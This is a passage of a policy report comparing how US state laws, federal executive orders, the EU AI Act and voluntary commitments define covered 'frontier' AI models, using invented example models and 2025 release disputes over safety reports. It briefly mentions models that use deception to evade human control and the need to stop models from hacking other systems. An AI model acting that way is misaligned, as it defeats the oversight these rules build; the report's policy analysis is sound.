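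But a higher threshold would also exclude some models that should be covered. Cedar, the most capable of the four invented models, took only 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At a threshold of 10^26, its developer would no longer have to notify anyone, while the much weaker Birch would still be above the threshold. The Commission could prevent this by adopting capability benchmarks together with the higher threshold, as Article 51 allows, but the criteria for systemic risk had a lower priority in the note that put the threshold review on the 2026 list.

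## Executive Order 14110 and the US state laws

The United States set a compute threshold before the EU did. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments and six weeks before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The order required companies to report to the federal government on certain models and computing clusters, whether or not they had made voluntary commitments.

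### The order's definition and its number

The order describes the models it is concerned with in words and then uses a number to decide which ones companies have to report. The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that:

- learned from broad data, generally through self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels)
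- has at least tens of billions of parameters
- is useful in a wide range of contexts
- performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety

The definition's examples of these tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and using deception to evade human control. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop people from using these abilities.

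The order's definition is close to the danger-based one that Anderljung and colleagues had published in July, and it is equally hard to apply before testing. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary set them, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

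The minimum number of parameters makes little difference to a model above the main threshold of 10^26 operations. By the European Commission's approximation, a model with 20 billion parameters would need more than 800 trillion tokens of training data to reach that threshold, but the larger of the Commission's two example datasets has only 18 trillion.

The July commitments, from the same administration, had defined their models by comparison with the industry's best, whereas the order used a fixed threshold of training compute. If three companies had each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, all three would have had to report, although the July clause might have covered only the first. A model that surpassed the industry's best with 5 × 10^25 operations would have been within the July clause but below the order's threshold. The order's threshold also applied to unreleased models, while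 the July promises to test and report concerned public releases.

The July clause left out models that excel only at a specialty such as protein design. The order's separate biological threshold partly filled this gap too, by requiring developers to report such models if they were large enough.

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But the order's 10^26 threshold remains in state law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in Biden's order. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the "covered frontier models" in a 2026 order that provides for voluntary oversight.

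### California's first attempt and the advice that followed

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's successor. SB 1047 would have let a new state board update this scope.

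At first the two tests would have selected nearly the same models, since Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million or more. But computing gets cheaper. If the price halved, 10^26 operations would cost $50 million, and the bill would cover only models above 2 × 10^26 operations. A cost test therefore raises the compute threshold automatically, without anyone deciding that the newly exempt models are safe.

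Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because of its scope. He warned in his veto message that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

Newsom then commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani et al., June 2025), which advises lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits the purpose of a rule. For example, an exemption based on revenue or headcount may be appropriate for protecting start-ups, while tests of a dangerous ability make more sense for preventing its misuse. The report recommends that lawmakers then consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easy the quantity used for the threshold is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

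The report cautions that a test based on company size could miss leading developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which may be small by conventional measures such as headcount. It could also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The report adds that models for different kinds of content need vastly different amounts of compute. It recommends that lawmakers provide a way to change the compute threshold and to replace compute as the metric.

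### SB 53's definitions

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has three definitions that build on one another:

- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute.
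- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. A large technology company can't avoid the revenue test by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. But if it invests in a start-up without controlling it, the investor's revenue doesn't count toward the start-up's total.

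All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report on each new frontier model by the time they make it available to others. The report includes the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and they must publish and follow a safety framework. The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These assessments therefore do not cover discrimination, which developers should report on under the Hiroshima code.

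A system card can serve as the transparency report. The White House and Hiroshima texts limit reports to "significant" releases, but the Act doesn't. The Act also sets a deadline, which the Seoul text doesn't.

The compute counted toward the 10^26 threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. The Act doesn't mention the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission's guidelines count.

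The rule is less clear when two companies each do part of the training. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total passes 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used enough on its own. Under a literal reading of the Act, the model then has no frontier developer, and nobody has to report on it. A court could instead add the first company's compute to the second's, since the total is supposed to include the original run. That reading would cover too many companies, though, because any small firm that fine-tuned an open frontier model would become a frontier developer.

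A company must also publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but each large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides what qualifies. If Heron's framework counts a gain of five benchmark points as substantial, Heron must publish a report for an update that gains six, or it could face a penalty of up to $1 million. Heron could choose a less demanding rule, but it would have to publish that rule. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they can decide case by case.

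The Act's whistleblower protections are broader than its reporting rules. They cover catastrophic risks from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An employee responsible for safety could therefore report a serious danger from a small model even though the company does not have to publish a report on it.

### New York and Illinois

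New York's RAISE Act originally used different tests, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that align the Act with California's law, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

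The amended definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's three almost word for word. The amendment widened the definition of a frontier model by dropping the cost test, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations now counts even if the training was cheap. But it replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that this narrowed the group with the heaviest duties.

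The amendment also removed the definition of "knowledge distillation" that appeared in a March 2025 New York State Senate version of the bill. A small distilled model now appears to count as a frontier model only if its own training passes 10^26 operations, even if it keeps most of its parent model's ability.

Unlike California's law, New York's Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. It also requires every large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. Without a current statement, a developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

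This filing makes it harder for a company to decide quietly that the law doesn't apply to it, as companies could under the earlier New York rule that Bommasani and colleagues criticised. The statement must identify the company, its main owners and its contacts, but the Act doesn't specifically require a list of models. The office could ask for one, since it decides what else the statement must contain. California has no equivalent register.

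Illinois's SB 315 adds the least on scope. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely tracks the other two states' definitions and thresholds. It differs in what it requires of large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require such companies to undergo annual independent audits.

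### What changed from the voluntary texts

The four invented models from the start of this report, and a fifth, Elm, show how the results differ. The best model already on the market scores 80. Elm scores 83 and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Its developer has raised billions from investors but earned only $200 million last year. The table assumes that every developer signed both voluntary texts and releases its model publicly. It uses a moving baseline and a strict reading of "match".

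| Invented model | July 2023 clause | Seoul footnote | EU AI Act | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | in | in | in | in, full duties |
| Birch | out | out | in, but the developer can contest this | in, full duties |
| Cedar | in | in | in | out |
| Dogwood | out | out | out unless the Commission designates it | out |
| Elm | in | in | in | in, lighter duties |

The state laws and the voluntary texts classify Birch and Cedar differently. Birch was trained with enough compute to be covered in all three states, and its developer can't contest this, though it could in the EU. Cedar leads the market but was trained with too little compute to be covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law as covering "the most advanced and resource-intensive AI models". The most advanced models are often the most resource-intensive too, but when they aren't,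 the law's coverage depends on the resources used.

In return, developers get much more certainty, because they no longer have to work out which rival is best, on which benchmark and on what date. A model also stays covered when a rival overtakes it. If Heron 3 took more than 10^26 operations, Wren's launch date doesn't affect Heron's duties in California.

The drawback is that the category will grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models currently exceed the threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will be well behind the leading models. They may still be dangerous, so the main problems with a growing category are that the word "frontier" becomes less accurate and that companies have to write reports on ordinary products.

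The revenue test is new too. The voluntary commitments applied to any company that signed them, so a small signatory such as Inflection made the same promises as Google. Under the state laws' revenue test, Elm's developer has to publish the basic facts but not a risk assessment, even though its model outperforms every model on the market. In California and New York, civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so even the duty to publish the basic facts is weakly enforced.

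Revenue is an odd measure of whether a company can afford safety work, because any developer that can pay for more than 10^26 operations has a lot of money, whether from customers or investors. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that passes the threshold in February keeps its lighter duties until the following January. The other problem raised in the California report, about large companies that only experiment with AI, doesn't arise here because the revenue test applies only to frontier developers.

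### What falls below the line

California's lawmakers knew that SB 53 left some models out. They acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments to address opposition narrowed the bill by removing foundation models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

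Some models below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations were already frontier models by other definitions. In the report that the law was meant to implement, Bommasani and colleagues gave eight examples of frontier models as of March 2025, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B. By the usual approximation, a model with 32 billion parameters would need to be trained on about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. QwQ-32B is therefore almost certainly below the threshold, and so not a frontier model under the law.

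The EU can designate a model like this if it is dangerous enough, but SB 53 gives no official that power. It only encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller foundation models. California also didn't keep the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models. A specialised model for designing viruses probably isn't a foundation model under SB 53 anyway, because the definition requires a model "designed for generality of output". Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it left out small, specialised models, then signed SB 53, which leaves them out too. His position is easier to defend than it sounds, because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and is less likely to give the public the "false sense of security" he had warned of, but the law still doesn't address his objection about small models.

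### Did the commitments lead to the laws?

There is good evidence that the voluntary commitments influenced what the state laws require, but not how they define the models.

SB 53's findings say that major developers have "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing frontier AI frameworks, but that not all of them report consistently enough. New York's findings use nearly the same words. Neither set of findings mentions the White House, Hiroshima or Seoul texts, though publishing such a framework was the central promise in Seoul.

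Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor of SB 53, said in July 2025 that the bill codified voluntary commitments by companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, a September 2025 press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, made the same claim and described the commitments as promises to conduct safety testing and establish safety protocols. The testing promise resembles the White House text and the protocol promise resembles the Seoul text, but the press release doesn't name either. In the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), another co-sponsor, the Secure AI Project, wrote that the framework requirement was in line with what companies had already promised.

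Supporters had a reason to stress this, because a law seems less burdensome if it asks companies to do what they already do. Still, the claim is plausible, since the framework requirement closely resembles the Seoul promise and the lawmakers' findings refer to the practice.

The compute threshold and revenue test in SB 53's definitions can't have come from the three voluntary texts, which contain neither. The 10^26 threshold had already appeared in SB 1047 and Biden's order. The Assembly committee says that SB 53 draws on SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the California report, and doesn't mention the voluntary texts' scope clauses.

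### Reviewing the definitions

California has a slow procedure for updating its three definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change any of them. It must consider whether developers can tell early that they are covered, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are essentially the three practical criteria from the California report. The department must also take account of similar thresholds elsewhere and align with any federal definition that suits the Act's purposes.

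The department can only advise, and the legislature has to pass any change. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General adjust the scope by regulation. The Secure AI Project had praised that provision as a way to follow the report's advice. A legislature is more accountable for the decision, but it may take a year or more to act, and models change a lot in that time.

The department must recommend a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This also brings back the comparison with other models that the compute threshold had replaced. If the leading models soon use 10^28 operations, the department would have a reason to raise the threshold, and a model could then fall outside the law because others had overtaken it. More efficient training, which the Assembly committee mentions, is a reason to lower the threshold,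 as Anderljung and colleagues had argued. The committee says the department may instead recommend tests based on capabilities, which could cover a model like Cedar without covering every weak model trained with the same amount of compute.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Singer was also a lead writer of the California report, so he is partly assessing an approach he helped design. The choice also matters beyond California, since *Trust but Verify* notes that SB 53 has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. It adds that dangers that were hypothetical a year earlier, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws, are now documented.

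According to Ziosi, the main purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, by having companies disclose their practices and letting the government check them. Its scope therefore matters more than that of an ordinary disclosure law. California has said it may need new legislation if smaller models or smaller developers become dangerous, but it requires no risk assessments from those developers. Unless someone reports an incident voluntarily or an outside researcher finds the problem, the state could be slow to learn that its threshold is in the wrong place.

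## The White House's voluntary texts of 2026

By June 2026 the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's reporting order, also wanted to see the most capable models before their public release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that wants Congress to legislate, traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. The White House then produced three voluntary texts in four months: an executive order, a framework for reviewing models before release, and a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities that six companies signed. The drafters could consult the compute thresholds in EU and state law and three years of complaints about vague wording.

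### A classified test of hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses the term "covered frontier model" but leaves officials to define it. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes that decision in consultation with other officials.

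None of the voluntary texts of 2023 and 2024 had given an official this job. The order's test also measures an ability directly, whereas the state laws count compute. The state laws therefore miss Cedar, the invented model that leads the market but needed little compute, while the order would cover it if it were good enough at hacking. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark of this kind is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order was. That seems right about the type of test, but a developer could tell whether it had to report under Biden's order by comparing its training figures with the threshold, and a developer in 2026 may not know the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified and that officials will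 share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The benchmark measures only hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would stay below the threshold if it were mediocre at breaking into computers. Biden's definition had listed biological weapons and evading human control alongside software flaws. The Congressional Research Service explains that the order directs agencies to harden government infrastructure against AI-enabled risks. The narrow test suits that purpose but works less well as a general definition of a dangerous model. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that favours stricter rules, wants Congress to make the scheme mandatory and extend it "beyond cyber threats to the full range of risks", according to News Times' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026).

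The order is broader than the earlier texts in one respect. It refers to "AI models" without requiring them to be generative or general-purpose, so a specialised program for finding software flaws could qualify. The July 2023 clause and the Seoul footnote would probably exclude it.

The word "threshold" also suggests a level of ability rather than a rank. If so, a model that matches Astra's hacking ability two years from now will still be covered, however far ahead the leaders are. This would fix one of the worst problems with a moving baseline. But the agencies have to "maintain" the process, and the NSA's director could raise the threshold as more models pass it, which outsiders wouldn't find out because the threshold is secret.

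The tools that testers give a model add another uncertainty. The order covers models, not systems, but a model might fall below the threshold when it can only write text and easily exceed it when it can run code and retry after each failure.

The order doesn't make clear who decides whether an individual model qualifies, because the sentence about the NSA's director most naturally refers to setting the threshold. Developers can "engage the Federal Government to determine whether" a model under development qualifies, but they don't have to. A developer therefore has to suspect that its model is near the threshold before the government can confirm whether it qualifies. Officials could presumably test the model after release, as any customer could, but that would be too late for an early review.

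Designation invites a review, but a developer may still want it for its model because it could bring in customers. The order tells officials to help government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

The order's clearest gap is models that a company uses only internally. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release a model "to other trusted partners". If the developer has no such plan, the 30 days never start. But a preview for a few chosen partners does count as a release under the order, whereas the July 2023 promise to test models covered only "major public releases".

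### The unpublished framework

The order asked for a voluntary framework through which developers could submit their models. A few days before the framework was due, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed "what counts as a frontier model" among the questions still open. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but didn't publish the text. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, an official replied that the White House doesn't have to broadcast a text just because it is unclassified.

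Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the best account of the definition, from people whom officials briefed on 4 August. They said that a covered frontier model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". On this account, the final version only partly answered the July question. It excludes open models but replaces "frontier" with two terms that are about as vague.

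It is also unclear how these conditions fit with the NSA's threshold. If a closed model from a small company passed the threshold two years after the leaders did, the order's test would cover it, but the framework might not, because the model would no longer be state-of-the-art. "State-of-the-art" would then bring back the moving baseline that a threshold avoids. The phrase could instead be shorthand for any model that passes the threshold, but then it adds nothing. "National security risks" raises the opposite problem, because it is broad enough to include help with biological weapons, which the benchmark wouldn't detect.

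The companies that attended the August briefing are not much better off than the public. They had seen and commented on a draft, but officials didn't let them scan or photograph the final version, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so they are essentially relying on memory. A compliance officer can't look up whether the definition reads "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Companies that weren't invited know even less. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry still didn't know which models the framework includes, or at what thresholds.

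In October, two Democratic senators asked officials how far the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later, the public still didn't know which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

The government could publish its definition and keep the benchmark's tasks classified. A single sentence could say that the definition covers closed models above a certain level of hacking ability. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tasks secret, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on published tasks, and the tasks might teach attackers something, but neither risk is a reason to hide the definition.

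The government's actions before the framework existed give some idea of which models it has in mind. According to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable on 12 June, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. All three were closed models from leading developers, which fits the definition that Axios' sources described. But these are easy cases, and they don't help a company work out whether the framework covers a model slightly behind the leaders, or a cheap one that is unusually good at hacking.

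The think tank argues that these actions make the framework voluntary in name only. If it is right, the vague definition matters more, because a company that guesses wrong could lose a product launch and not just face criticism. The June order doesn't compare models with one another, but the think tank's article describes covered models as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced ones, and calls this "a moving relative benchmark". That is the British wording of 2023, and it doesn't appear in the order.

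Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' sources. A nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will get. But the developer then has little time to change anything, and the request moves the review even further from models that a company trains and uses privately, which can also do harm. Axios reported in September that the framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release, a gap exposed by the breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

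### Open models

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and specifies that nothing in it should restrict them once they have been released. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, officials told companies that they might drop the exemption later.

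The exemption makes the framework narrower than the July 2023 clause. Under that clause, a company that published a model's weights no longer had to protect them, but it still had to test and report on the model if it outperformed the industry's best. Under the 2026 framework, the same company has no review to take part in. Yet early review is arguably most useful for open models, because a developer who discovers a danger can withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

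The exemption is also awkward to apply before release, when every model is closed because only the developer has the weights. Whether a model is exempt therefore depends on what the developer intends to do with it. A developer could skip the review by announcing an open release and then change its mind. This probably won't tempt the leading companies, which earn money by selling access to closed models, but the exemption gives a company undecided between open and closed release a new reason to choose open.

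Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy defended the exemption in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The framework depends on cooperation before release, and Chinese companies have little interest in pleasing the US government. This is a good argument about foreign developers, but it doesn't explain the exemption for American ones, who could submit an open model for review as easily as a closed one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, thought the different treatment could even help Chinese open-source companies.

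### The Joint Commitment

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the end of September. Its four points centre on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies are to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of a model, give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems, and have an independent committee of the board review progress reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

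Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes these as controls for "frontier AI models". Neither account mentions a baseline, a threshold or an official who decides which models qualify. If the commitment has no such test, each signatory must choose its own. OpenAI's two frameworks already use different tests, so the company could give an auditor a different list of models under each.

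The signatories differ in how close they are to the frontier. The Center for American Progress considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead, and names Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the others that develop frontier models. Microsoft didn't sign, and the think tank doesn't name xAI, which did. If "frontier" covers only models that match the leaders', Meta and Nvidia could argue that some or all of their models are outside the commitment, just as trailing signatories could under the Seoul text.

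Outsiders can check whether a company has an independent board committee without knowing which models the commitment covers, so that part of the commitment works without a definition. For audits, however, someone has to decide which models the auditor examines. Brundage and colleagues would avoid this choice by having auditors examine the whole developer, but an undefined commitment also lets a company show auditors only its flagship model.

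The reported controls suit models that a company uses only internally. Monitoring a model so that it doesn't hack other systems makes sense as soon as the model can act, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. The July 2023 text tied testing and reporting to a public release, but Duball's description doesn't tie this monitoring to one. If companies read the commitment as covering internal use, this may be its most useful improvement on the 2023 text.

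In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also presented it to reporters as a start. Some provisions can be added later, but it would be awkward to wait to specify which models the commitment covers, because the companies' first audits will depend on it.

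Two voluntary texts from outside the White House do little to clarify the term. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 have "frontier" in their title, but a company can't tell from that word alone which of its models count. The ten Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have signed, aim at a human-centred approach to "the development and application" of AI, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. That aim concerns AI in general rather than a particular group of models.

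### Compared with July 2023

The entries for the framework and the Joint Commitment rest on press accounts.

| | July 2023 clause | June 2026 order | August 2026 framework | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | generative models | AI models | closed models | frontier models |
| Baseline | the best released models | a classified level of hacking ability | "state-of-the-art", undefined | none reported |
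| Who decides | each company | the NSA's director sets the threshold | not reported | apparently each company |
| Models used only in-house | only the duty to protect weights | no provision | companies asked for models close to release | probably covered by the monitoring |
| Open models | covered, but the duty to protect weights ends at release | not excluded | excluded | no exclusion reported |

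The June order's test is clearly better for the government than the July 2023 clause, because the NSA can measure a model and reach an answer that doesn't depend on when a rival launches or how a company interprets "overall more powerful". But it leaves everyone else less able to check a company's decisions. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in 2025, a reporter could ask the company about it, and OpenAI could point to a published clause that others could read and dispute. A company that skips the 2026 review can claim that its model was below the threshold or wasn't state-of-the-art, and nobody can check that claim without access to the classified results or the unpublished text.

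## GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro under each definition

Between February and April 2025, OpenAI and Google released three models that tested the published definitions in practice. Both companies had signed the July 2023 White House text and the Seoul commitments, so each had promised to report publicly on some of its models. The disputes were over which models needed a report and how soon after launch it was due.

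### What the companies released and published

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February as a "research preview", at first only for subscribers who paid $200 a month. In the system card, published the same day, OpenAI (2025) called GPT-4.5 its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" but wrote that it "is not a frontier model". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that the company deleted the latter statement within hours, for unclear reasons.

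OpenAI explained what it meant in the original card. GPT-4.5 added no "net-new frontier capabilities" to those of the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. It also did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities. In one set of hacking exercises, it solved 53% of the high-school-level problems but only 2% of the professional-level ones. OpenAI rated the overall risk as medium and gave METR access to an early version for a week. The deleted line therefore did not change what the public learned about GPT-4.5, but it shows that OpenAI judged the frontier by ability rather than size.

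On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, without a system card. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after its* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. Later that month, in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing on OpenAI's newest*, a spokesperson cited the July 2023 clause and the Preparedness Framework's rule about deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold.

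GPT-4.1 was still a substantial release. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4.1*, notes that it beat GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks and could take in about a million tokens at once. OpenAI announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 for developers in July because GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better at much lower cost. GPT-4.1 was initially available only to developers, but OpenAI added it to ChatGPT a month later "by popular request" (Willison, 2025).

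Google's dispute lasted longer. TIME and a briefing by an activist group, PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, give the main dates:

- **25 March:** Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, with no safety report. Within days it opens the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.
- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, tells TechCrunch that there is no report because the release is experimental.
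- **16 April:** Google publishes a short model card, 22 days after the launch, with a nearly identical "preview" version of the model.
- **28 April:** Google updates the card with 17 pages on specific evaluations. These found significant improvements in areas including hacking, but none that Google considered dangerous yet.
- **29 August:** PauseAI's British branch publishes an open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians, who accuse Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments.

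Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the ones from Seoul.

### A weak model or an early launch

OpenAI and Google gave different reasons for publishing no report on launch day. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was too weak for the commitments to apply, which would mean it never owes a report on that model. Google argued that the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro was only a trial, so the report could wait. It didn't deny that the model was at the frontier, and later called it "our most capable model yet" in a technical report.

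OpenAI's argument depends on the scope clause. Google's depends on other words, such as "significant", which limits the releases that need a report under the White House and Hiroshima texts. The Seoul promise to report publicly has no such limit. However, companies promised to assess risks before "deploying" a model, and a company could deny that a trial is a deployment. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) rejects that argument, saying that when anyone on the internet can use a frontier system, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

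The letter is right about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had already offered the model to all its free users, to get its "most intelligent model into more people's hands asap", when Doshi described experimental launches as limited ones that let Google collect feedback and improve a model before the full launch. A trial open to hundreds of millions of people is a significant public release on any ordinary reading. Calling a launch experimental doesn't have to delay a report either, since GPT-4.5 was also a preview, with a much smaller audience at first, and had a system card from the first day.

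OpenAI has also published a report after a launch. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) promised a system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, "before we expand access". According to TIME, the card came 22 days after the tool's release, the same delay as Google's. OpenAI's promise did tie the report to an event that outsiders could see, whereas a company can call a model experimental for as long as it likes.

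Google had a better defence in that none of the three voluntary texts sets a deadline, so a report 22 days later doesn't break the wording of any of them. The delay wasn't unusually long either, since OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and dates its system card to August.

The complaint about the content of Google's report is stronger than the one about its timing. Under the July 2023 text, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces in full, a report should include the safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first model card had only a brief section on safety tests. By that standard, Google arguably had no adequate report until 28 April, 34 days after the launch.

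### How each definition applies

The table assumes that all three launches were public releases. "In" means that the definition covers the model, which doesn't always mean that the company had to publish a report. The two laws didn't yet apply to any of these releases, so their rows are hypothetical.

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2025 | 27 February | 14 April | 25 March |
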